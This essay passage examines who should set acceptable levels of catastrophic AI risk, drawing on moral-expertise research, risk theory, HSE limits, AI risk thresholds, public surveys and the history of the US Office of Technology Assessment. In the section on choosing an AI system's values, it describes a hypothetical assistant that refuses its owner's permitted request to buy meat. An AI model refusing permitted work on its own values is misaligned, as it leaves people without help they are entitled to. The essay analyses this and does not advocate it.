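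Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch, sending the boxcar down a sidetrack where it would kill one person. The other was to push one person into its path or, in another version, to drop the person there through a trapdoor. Among all participants who read the switch and push cases, 24% rated them as morally equal when the switch case came first and 45% when it came second. The order affected philosophers' ratings no less than those of other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases as equal rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second.

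The study also tested attitudes to risk. Participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. A similar scenario involved a nuclear meltdown. In the first scenario they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% did when it was about people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

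Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing each case. They took nearly twice as long as the others, but the wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better, though there were too few of them to rule out a small advantage.

People may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because philosophers who knew about such experiments would have known what the wording meant.

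A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, with results slightly more favorable to philosophers. In one scenario, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers, but it would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five people saved or the one killed, while the philosophers' answers didn't change significantly. But that result would not hold after correcting for testing several effects at once, and the framing of the disease scenario still swayed the philosophers. Across all five scenarios, the two groups did not differ significantly.

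The experiments tested quick answers to artificial puzzles. A panel advising on a real AI model would have weeks to compare descriptions and argue about them, and philosophers might then do better than others. Still, the experiments give no reason to value a philosopher's first reaction to a risk more than anyone else's. The panel might reject a gamble described by the number of survivors and accept the same gamble described by the number of deaths.

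### Whether ethicists behave better

Good conduct might be another sign of good judgment. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) collected 18 measures of how ethics professors behave. When professors received emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, 62% of ethicists replied, compared with 59% of other philosophers and 58% of professors in other fields. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. Most of the measures showed no significant difference. In the pooled observations from 17 of them, ethicists fell short in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%.

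Ethicists held stricter views on some subjects. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey in which 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

This is weak evidence about their judgment, because people often fail to do what they correctly think is right. A doctor who smokes may still give good advice about smoking. But the results mean the public can't assume that an ethicist with power over a very profitable technology would resist pressure or temptation better than anyone else.

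### The problem of credentials

Laypeople can check some experts' predictions for themselves, as Goldman's eclipse example showed. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, they can vouch for the people they train. A medical degree therefore gives patients some reason to trust a doctor even if they have never checked that doctor's results.

Moral experts have no obvious way to start such a chain. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that moral claims lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". McGrath adds that philosophers have studied moral questions thoroughly without reaching agreement. She isn't contradicting Singer, because she accepts that moral experts may exist, but she thinks that nobody can now identify them, even the experts themselves.

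Even a disaster wouldn't prove that a council of ethicists had been wrong to approve an AI model, because the council could reply that the risk was worth taking and the world was unlucky. People can learn from the results of some moral advice. Someone who takes a friend's advice to forgive her brother will see how the reconciliation goes, and over the years she may notice whose advice tends to help. A single decision to risk everyone's lives doesn't give people a series of results to learn from.

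Sherman thinks McGrath goes too far if she means that everyone's moral judgment deserves equal trust. He tentatively believes that human cloning is not inherently wrong. If everyone's judgment deserved equal trust, a poll showing that a large majority disagreed would require him to be highly confident that he was wrong. McGrath conceded that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents' moral judgment, because many of those opponents had a financial interest in the slave trade.

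Outsiders can therefore sometimes identify worse judges, even if they can't identify the best ones. In decisions about AI, if someone's wealth depends on releasing a model, that is a reason to doubt their judgment. Excluding such people would still leave very many others, with no agreed way to choose a moral expert from among them.

### When people prefer an AI's advice

Recent studies suggest that many people would accept an AI as a moral adviser. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by an AI, without telling them the source of each one. They rated the AI's reasoning above people's on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

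Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, using dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. Americans rated the advice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

These ratings show that people find the advice sensible and might well follow it. They don't show that the advice is right, because the raters could judge it only by their own moral views. A high score could mean that the AI reasons well or that its advice matches what people already believe. Developers also train such models partly on human ratings, which favors answers that people like. Goldman's warning about experts who sound smooth and quick therefore applies especially to these models.

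Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that even a very reliable AI's answer should add to a person's own reasons instead of replacing them, and that people should not defer to an AI outside the field in which it has proved reliable. Nobody knows how to prove an AI's reliability on disputed moral questions, so by Lange's standard people should treat its moral advice as an argument to consider.

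### Whether people should defer

It seems sensible to take a doctor's word on whether a mole is cancerous, but someone who takes a friend's word on whether eating meat is wrong seems to have missed something. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, thinks such doubts about relying on others' moral judgment are a problem for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have right answers whatever anyone thinks.

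*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simple explanation for why moral deference seems odd. Deferring to an equal seems odd on any subject, and people usually regard one another as equals on moral questions. If that is the whole explanation, moral deference would be fine once someone had shown that they were a better judge.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that morality requires understanding as well as correct answers. Someone who understands why a lie is wrong can explain the reason in her own words and apply it to a new case. If she only trusts a reliable friend, she may do the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. Understanding matters even more for officials. A minister who approved a dangerous model because three ethicists told her to could not tell a citizen why the risk was acceptable.

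Paulina Sliwa replies in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often have good reasons to rely on moral advice, for instance when they know their own interests may bias them. David Enoch goes further in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He considers someone who must decide whether to support a war and has a friend who is a better judge of such questions. If following the friend makes her less likely to support an unjust war, insisting on her own judgment risks other people's lives for the sake of her own understanding.

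Enoch's argument is convincing when lives are at stake, but it depends on good evidence that the friend is a better judge, and McGrath thinks such evidence is missing on disputed questions. The argument also concerns only what the decision-maker should do, so concluding that the friend should command the army would be the expert/boss fallacy. Archard adds that moral philosophers shouldn't want others to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy.

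### Choosing an AI system's values

Developers face a version of this problem when they decide which values to train into a model. Steingrüber and Baum compare an epistocratic approach, which takes those values from moral theories or experts, with a democratic one, which takes them from the people the model affects. Developers can use the same training technique for either approach. In constitutional AI, for example, they train a model to follow a written list of principles, which could come from a few philosophers or from a citizens' vote.

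Experts who can't prove which moral theory is correct could weight each theory by how likely they think it is. Suppose they give a 70% chance to a theory that values some action at 1 point, and 30% to one that values it at −10. The weighted total is −2.3, so they would train the model not to take that action. This lets them act without settling the argument between the theories. But critics can dispute the percentages and question whether a point means the same thing in both theories.

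Democratic methods have a similar difficulty. They start from values, such as giving everyone an equal vote, that a vote can't justify without circular reasoning. Adopting only the principles that everyone accepts may leave too few to guide a model.

Steingrüber and Baum also ask when a model's values coerce the people who use it. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily go to the shop or use a different assistant, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. If everyone has to shop through the same assistant, the refusal is a serious restriction. So experts might be able to choose a model's values without coercing anyone, as long as people can choose between models with different values.

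The mix of expert and public judgment that Steingrüber and Baum favour would therefore include safeguards against monopoly and against models that are too similar to one another. Experts could decide some kinds of case and the public others, though Steingrüber and Baum leave open how to divide them.

Having a choice of models is a good remedy for unwelcome values in an assistant, because a person who dislikes one company's assistant can switch to another. It doesn't work for the risk of catastrophe, because a dangerous model, once released, puts people at risk whichever assistant they use.

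### If there is a right amount of risk

Moral experts could settle how much risk to accept only if the question has a right answer. It may have one. If so, Ruth and Daniel, who agreed about the chance of a catastrophe but not about how bad it would be, can't both be right, and a good enough moral judge could correct at least one of them. But the public would still need a way to recognise that judge.

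People who build AI have no special claim to be that judge. Singer's good judge has relevant information, a grasp of moral arguments, time to think and some protection against bias. AI builders have much of the information, but their training teaches them little about moral arguments, competition leaves them short of time, and many own shares that could rise in value if the model succeeds. A particular engineer might still judge risks wisely, but so might a nurse or a court judge, and the engineer's wisdom wouldn't come from skill at training models.

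### If reasonable people can differ about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that two rational people can make different choices even if they agree on every probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be. In her theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

worst + r(q) × (best − worst)

Here q is the chance of the best outcome, and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. For a risk-neutral person, r(q) = q, and the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A more cautious person might have r(q) = q². An even chance of 100 points or nothing is then worth 25 points to her instead of 50. The points already measure how much the outcomes matter to her, so her caution is separate from the fact that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person.

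Suppose Maya and Ruth agree that releasing a model has a 0.7% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that success is worth 1 point, a catastrophe −99 and holding the model back zero. Ruth is risk-neutral, so she values release at −99 + 0.993 × 100, or 0.3 points, and would release the model. Maya squares the 0.993 probability of success, which gives about 0.986, so she values release at −0.4 points and would hold the model back. On Buchak's view, neither has made a mistake.

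A philosopher could still help Maya and Ruth by pointing out inconsistencies in their choices, or by arguing that some attitude to risk is too reckless or too timid to be reasonable. But an expert who told Maya to adopt Ruth's attitude would only be expressing a preference.

In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If this is right, a company's founders may bet their own savings as boldly as they like, but they shouldn't be as bold with the public's safety. Someone would still have to decide where reasonable caution ends, and the rule doesn't always favour delay. If a model might help to stop a pandemic, withholding it also has a terrible worst case, and a cautious person would have to compare that with the worst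 case of releasing it.

Skill in building AI may help someone estimate q, but it has no bearing on r. People who start AI companies may well be unusually comfortable with risk, which is a reason not to treat their attitude as typical.

### If consent is what matters

The third possibility is that a risk is acceptable only if the people exposed to it agree. Mountaineers willingly take risks that no employer may impose on an office worker. On this view, a 0.1% risk that people have refused could be wrong even though a 1% risk they had accepted could be permissible. Even a perfect judge of risk would therefore have no right to decide for them.

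Nobody can get consent from everyone at risk, so a collective procedure has to stand in for it. Defenders of such a procedure must explain why its result binds people who voted against the risk and people who had no vote, including future generations. Surveys of how much risk people say they would tolerate could inform the procedure, but answering a survey isn't giving consent.

People can't meaningfully consent to a danger they don't know about, so AI builders have a duty to share what they know. Their knowledge doesn't give them a right to accept the danger on other people's behalf.

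Builders might reply that people can't judge how bad an outcome would be unless they understand it, and that only specialists understand what losing control of an AI system would involve. Similarly, a cancer nurse knows much better than a new patient what chemotherapy is like. But she describes it as honestly as she can, and the patient decides whether the extra months are worth it.

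## Setting the level of AI risk to accept

Governments decide how much risk the public must bear whenever they license an aircraft or a power station, and they have done so without finding a moral expert to settle the question. They and their advisers have studied the risks people already run, asked people what they would accept, weighed costs against benefits, and set yearly limits on the chance of death.

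### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident statistics how much risk society accepts. He assumed that past accidents reveal consistent preferences, and that those preferences last long enough to guide future decisions. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also concluded that the risk they accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk if an activity became twice as beneficial.

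In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data and got different results. Starr's evidence included the higher wages of miners in more dangerous jobs, but he had treated their whole wage as payment for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, risk rose in direct proportion to the remaining pay. For other voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, though they had only three data points. Doubling the benefit would then justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, so the data gave no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks.

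Accident statistics also can't show what people believed about a risk when they took it. This is a serious problem for AI. Using a chatbot doesn't show that someone accepts a chance of catastrophe, because she would face the same chance if she stopped.

### Asking people and counting costs

In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which suggests that Starr's statistics had recorded what people put up with rather than what they found acceptable. They would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Asking people directly assumes that they have fairly stable views about very small probabilities and can express them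 as numbers.

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on both costs and benefits, much as the release formula does with B and L. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looked at how other industries set their limits and found that few regulators had done such an analysis systematically. Most seemed to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators were an exception. They used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships.

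Suppose that ratio were $2 billion of revenue for each death. An AI industry earning $200 billion a year would then be allowed to cause 100 deaths a year, or 200 if its revenue doubled. Few people would agree that higher sales entitle a company to cause more deaths. Koessler and colleagues add that revenue leaves out many of AI's possible benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries.

### The British limits

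Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then also licensed nuclear plants, published its risk limits and invited the public to comment. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led an inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, recommended this in 1986 because he thought evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gave the figures, although many experts believed that ordinary people couldn't understand them or didn't want to know them. HSE revised the document in 1992 after public comments and another inquiry.

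| Yearly chance of death for one person | How HSE used it | A similar risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should normally face | Work in the most dangerous mining jobs |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public | Death in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for people near a new nuclear station | Death at work in the safest industries |
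| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

HSE distinguishes between accepting a risk, which means taking it more or less as it is, and tolerating it. People tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit and trust somebody to keep it under control. If a risk is between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, the company must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The company can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

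The limits partly reflect convention and what industry could achieve. HSE set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers'. The second inquiry called for a limit ten times stricter for a new nuclear station, and HSE adopted this as its benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could meet it. HSE kept the looser limit for other plants.

Accidents that kill many people at once need a separate limit. HSE based its limit on a judgment about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, proposed treating the risk at a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

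For AI, the separate limit for large accidents is much stricter than the limit on each person's risk. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's own risk would be just within the British limit for the public, but the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%. Under the limit for large accidents, if the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that could kill a million people must have a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million. HSE meant this limit for industrial sites and warned that it might not suit other kinds of danger. Nobody can currently show that a frontier model meets such a strict standard.

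### Whether the public's fears are mistakes

Slovic and his colleagues also asked 15 risk experts to rank the 30 activities and technologies. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each caused, and they put nuclear power 20th. The League members put it first, although they estimated that it killed fewer people in an average year than any other item on the list. In this and later research, Slovic found that people's judgments of risk also depended on how much they dreaded the harm, whether they could control their exposure to it, and how fairly the risks and benefits were shared.

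The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers much of this mistaken. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he argues that people overestimate dangers they can easily call to mind and, when an outcome frightens them, pay too little attention to how unlikely it is. He wants officials to use cost-benefit analysis to correct these errors. *Risk within reason* similarly argues that society overreacts to terrorism and traces of cancer-causing chemicals but does too little about cars and diet. Such mistakes lead to deaths if they divert money from greater dangers.

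One way to tell a factual mistake from a difference in values is to ask whether better figures would change the person's mind. Accurate crash statistics might reassure someone who thinks plane crashes are common. But a lower estimate of deaths wouldn't answer someone who objects to a chemical plant because its neighbours bear the danger while people elsewhere get the benefits.

British regulators have acted on complaints of this kind. In the late 1990s, gas accidents in Britain killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took action against landlords who endangered their tenants to save the cost of a simple safety check.

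Dread is harder to classify because it can make people exaggerate a danger, but it can also reflect a reasonable view that a disaster that wipes out a whole town is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Sunstein's argument doesn't show that the public worries too much about AI. People could overestimate the danger because films make an AI takeover easy to imagine, or underestimate it because nobody can remember a real AI catastrophe. Experts also have no reliable death count they could use to correct either mistake.

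### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit for AI. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a certain size. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer has to add safeguards. It might concern how much the model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

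Risk thresholds directly address the harm people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. Capabilities are easier to test, but they are an imperfect guide to danger, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society could defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

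Suppose a government will tolerate at most a 1 in 100,000 increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. Analysts estimate that ten people a year would seriously attempt one, and that a model would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The model would then add about 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, which is 100 times the limit. The capability threshold should be low enough to include this model, and the model's safeguards would have to remove 99% of the added risk. If 100 people a year would attempt an attack instead, the safeguards would have to remove 99.9%.

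A company that wants to release a model could make it pass by assuming fewer attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, or having regulators check the company's estimates or make their own. They also think that setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

### What companies and the EU have adopted

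At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define the thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds were the most common approach in companies' safety frameworks.

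OpenAI and Anthropic still judge for themselves whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. In doing so, Anthropic may take into account the marginal risk its own model adds. Koessler and colleagues favour measuring added risk when AI makes an existing danger worse, but they warn about counting the models rivals are expected to release. Each company could then justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others will be reckless.

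The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also lets the company judge first which risks are acceptable. A company that signs the safety chapter defines its own tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains why they are appropriate. It must allow a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. The European Commission can still restrict the model, but the Code gives no figure for the chance of catastrophe that the EU would tolerate.

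### What the public says it would accept

An Australian survey comes closest to asking people for such a figure. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 933 Australians answered questions in late 2025. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI would solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years. By the release formula, a risk-neutral person who refuses that offer thinks the catastrophe would be at least 99 times as bad as those benefits would be good.

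In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high. If the half who didn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, at least 44% of the sample must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since people can expect a high standard and still accept less for an enormous benefit, but it would be a mistake to treat either as the public's fixed limit.

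Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying also needs careful interpretation. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so the claim implies some 600,000 deaths a year from AI, or about five full airliners crashing every day. AI isn't killing people at that rate now. The figure is an average that reflects a small chance of an enormous disaster, and people may feel differently about that than about a steady loss of life.

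MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts surveyed in 2026 gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, five were still above 10%, according to UQ News (2026). Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider such risks intolerable.

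He is right if the estimates are roughly correct and the harms are comparable. But a harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or damaged society on a similar scale, for instance by destroying democratic norms. Even if each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would be 100 times as bad as $100 billion of damage. A country might well tolerate a higher chance of the financial loss than of the deaths.

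The wording of a question can change the answers considerably. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan (2025) surveyed 1,413 Australians and found that they were less negative about AI when asked about its effects on them personally, though 61% still said it created more problems than it solved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the event's audience gave a much higher probability of catastrophe than AI researchers partly because the audience chose from ranges instead of writing in a number. The question put to the audience also asked about AI advancing "unimpeded". A survey meant to guide a legal limit should therefore present the same choice in several ways, including in terms of deaths and in terms of survivors, and say what people would lose by waiting.

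### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under the statement, the ban would last until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

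The institute also published a US poll in which 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the poll's summary called "fast, unregulated development" (quoted under plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of the 95% may want fast development with regulation, or have no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement, though it doesn't show what chance of disaster people would accept.

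The statement gives both scientists and the public a veto, so neither could go ahead with the technology without the other. This partly answers Estlund's complaint about expert rule. But scientists can't agree that something is safe until somebody decides how much risk counts as safe. If they set that level themselves, they are also making a decision that belongs to the public. To avoid this, the public could first settle on a level of risk, and scientists could then judge whether a particular plan meets it.

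The signatories also do not say who would decide whether a consensus is broad enough or public support strong enough. Because experts disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe, a small group of dissenters might keep the ban in place for decades. The signatories may accept that, but the delay would harm people who might have benefited from superintelligence.

### Who should set the number

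If a legislature sets the limit, voters can see who chose it and campaign to change it. But legislators may promise zero risk, which no technology can achieve, or choose a strict-sounding figure that nobody can measure. They may also be slow to change it. Limits can also differ widely between countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British upper limit for transporting dangerous substances that is 100,000 times as high as a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. A Swiss limit on AI would not protect people in Switzerland the way a limit on chemical plants can, because a model released elsewhere could still harm them.

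A regulator can revise a limit more quickly and has staff who understand the evidence. But its figures can mislead people who apply them without knowing where they came from. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues make this complaint about industry's use of the British targets in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. A regulator that copied those targets for AI would repeat the mistake on a larger scale. A regulator might also come to depend on the companies for information and gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable.

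A developer knows its own model best, but it gains from a loose limit on risk and can loosen a numerical limit without changing the number. For example, it could count only harms that occur within 12 months, which would leave out a biological weapon that took two years to build. Auditors like those the White House Accord calls for could check whether a company's controls work, but that wouldn't make its level of risk acceptable to anyone else.

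Even careful developers can together create too much risk. If five companies each release four models a year, and each release has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% a year and 18% over ten years. HSE recognised the same problem with nuclear power, where the risks from individual reactors add up. Only a body with authority over the whole industry can set a limit on the total risk.

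The best arrangement would have legislators decide how high a chance of each harm the public should tolerate, in total and from a single release. A regulator would turn those limits into capability thresholds and check the companies' estimates, and the companies could choose their own safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and a regulator could propose the figures. But HSE, after publishing its own figures, said that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a matter for "Parliament and the public".

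While estimates remain unreliable, the law could require further tests and the regulator's permission before the release of a model that seems to exceed the limit, rather than ban it automatically. Legislators would still need their own advisers, because they can't judge whether a limit is too loose, or whether a regulator is enforcing it, if all their evidence comes from the regulator and the companies.

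## Advising legislators: the US Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) provided the US Congress with its own technical advisers from 1974 to 1995. Its staff carried out technology assessments, which are organised studies of a technology's likely effects and what decision-makers could do about them. The office could advise Congress but had no power to make decisions.

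### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s, Congress voted on large science programmes after hearing mainly from the agencies that ran them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. Bartlett wanted Congress to have its own scientists, because the scientists who testified for a programme had often designed it and would spend the money. In a 1972 debate, Representative Charles Mosher said the executive agencies' expertise left Congress "outmanned and outgunned".

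AI companies now have a similar advantage. Their lobbyists are offering legislators draft bills, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Under one draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A legislator with no independent adviser might not notice that "imminent" excludes dangers that take years to develop.

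### How the office worked

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives, half of them from each party. The director also sat on the board but had no vote. Neither party could carry a decision alone, because each held six of the twelve votes. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner.

The chair of any congressional committee could ask for a study, on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Ordinary members of Congress had to persuade a chair, the board or the director to act for them.

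For each assessment, the staff brought in contractors, an advisory panel and outside reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes panels that brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed. A separate council, made up of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies, could review the office's work if the board asked.

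Graves and Schuman's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020) reports that an assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. At its peak, the office had about 140 permanent staff, many contractors and a budget of $22 million a year. It produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

The Office of Technology Assessment's reports set out options and their likely effects without recommending one. The National Academies, which also advise Congress, usually ask a group of experts to agree on what Congress should do. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought many members of Congress would rather see the pros and cons of each option and make up their own minds.

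### The missile defence studies

In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The following year the office published a background paper on it by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was so remote that it should not be the basis of public expectations or national policy.

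The first half of that conclusion is a technical judgment, but the second half comes close to a recommendation. Suppose a shield could stop 800 of 1,000 warheads. One senator might think it worth the money because it would save many cities. Another might object that 200 warheads could still destroy the country and that the Soviet Union would respond by building more. Engineers can help estimate how many warheads would get through, but their expertise doesn't settle how much the country should pay for partial protection. Carter had some reason to focus on a near-perfect defence, because Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

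The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned its accuracy, so the director, John Gibbons, chose three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised Gibbons to keep it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. The office refused to withdraw the paper.

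In late 1985 Congress used a spending law to request a fuller study of whether the system was feasible and could survive an attack. In its 1988 report, the office found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, mainly because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions. The office explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. Like Anthropic's phrase "significantly assist", the word included a judgment about how much risk matters.

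The report didn't tell Congress whether to build the system, and members of Congress drew different conclusions from the office's work. Senator Jesse Helms called that work "pernicious and distorted". The physicist and former congressman Rush Holt later said that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed" and that the office had said so. Congress kept funding the research, but with less money than the administration requested. Many members already had doubts about the cost, so it is hard to tell how much the office's studies influenced the funding.

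### Why serving both parties encouraged neutrality

The office didn't start out neutral. Some board members had their own aides working inside it, and a newspaper columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and Congress had cut the budget. The board then stopped hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. Gibbons, who became director in 1979, deliberately stayed out of partisan fights.

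In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes this change to the office's position. He argues that whether experts close to politics become partisan depends on whom they serve. An adviser to a president serves one person and can gain by supporting that person's policies. The office served many committees and needed money from Congress every year. Taking sides would have pleased some members but angered others who could cut its budget, so it had a practical reason to be neutral.

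A 1991 research project by two think tanks found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), the project attributed this largely to the office's "efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

The same incentive might not protect people whom neither party represents. If both parties wanted AI companies to move quickly, an office that worried mainly about offending a party could leave out the option of slowing down. Neutrality also won the office few committed defenders.

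### The criticisms

Peha thought the most common complaint, even from supporters, was that the office was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. The office also gave briefings and testimony, which were quicker, and many of its reports stayed useful for years. Delay matters most when the subject changes quickly. If METR's time horizons for AI models kept rising at the pace described earlier, they would grow 36-fold during the office's average assessment.

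The charge of bias came mostly from Republicans, who were in the minority in the House throughout the office's active life. Their main example was missile defence, and the Heritage Foundation said staff had put discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. But in the same 1984 paper, it praised the office's quality controls, saying they were as careful as those of other congressional agencies. One disputed subject isn't enough to show that 750 publications leaned one way, but staff could have shared assumptions without noticing, and an evenly divided board couldn't rule that out.

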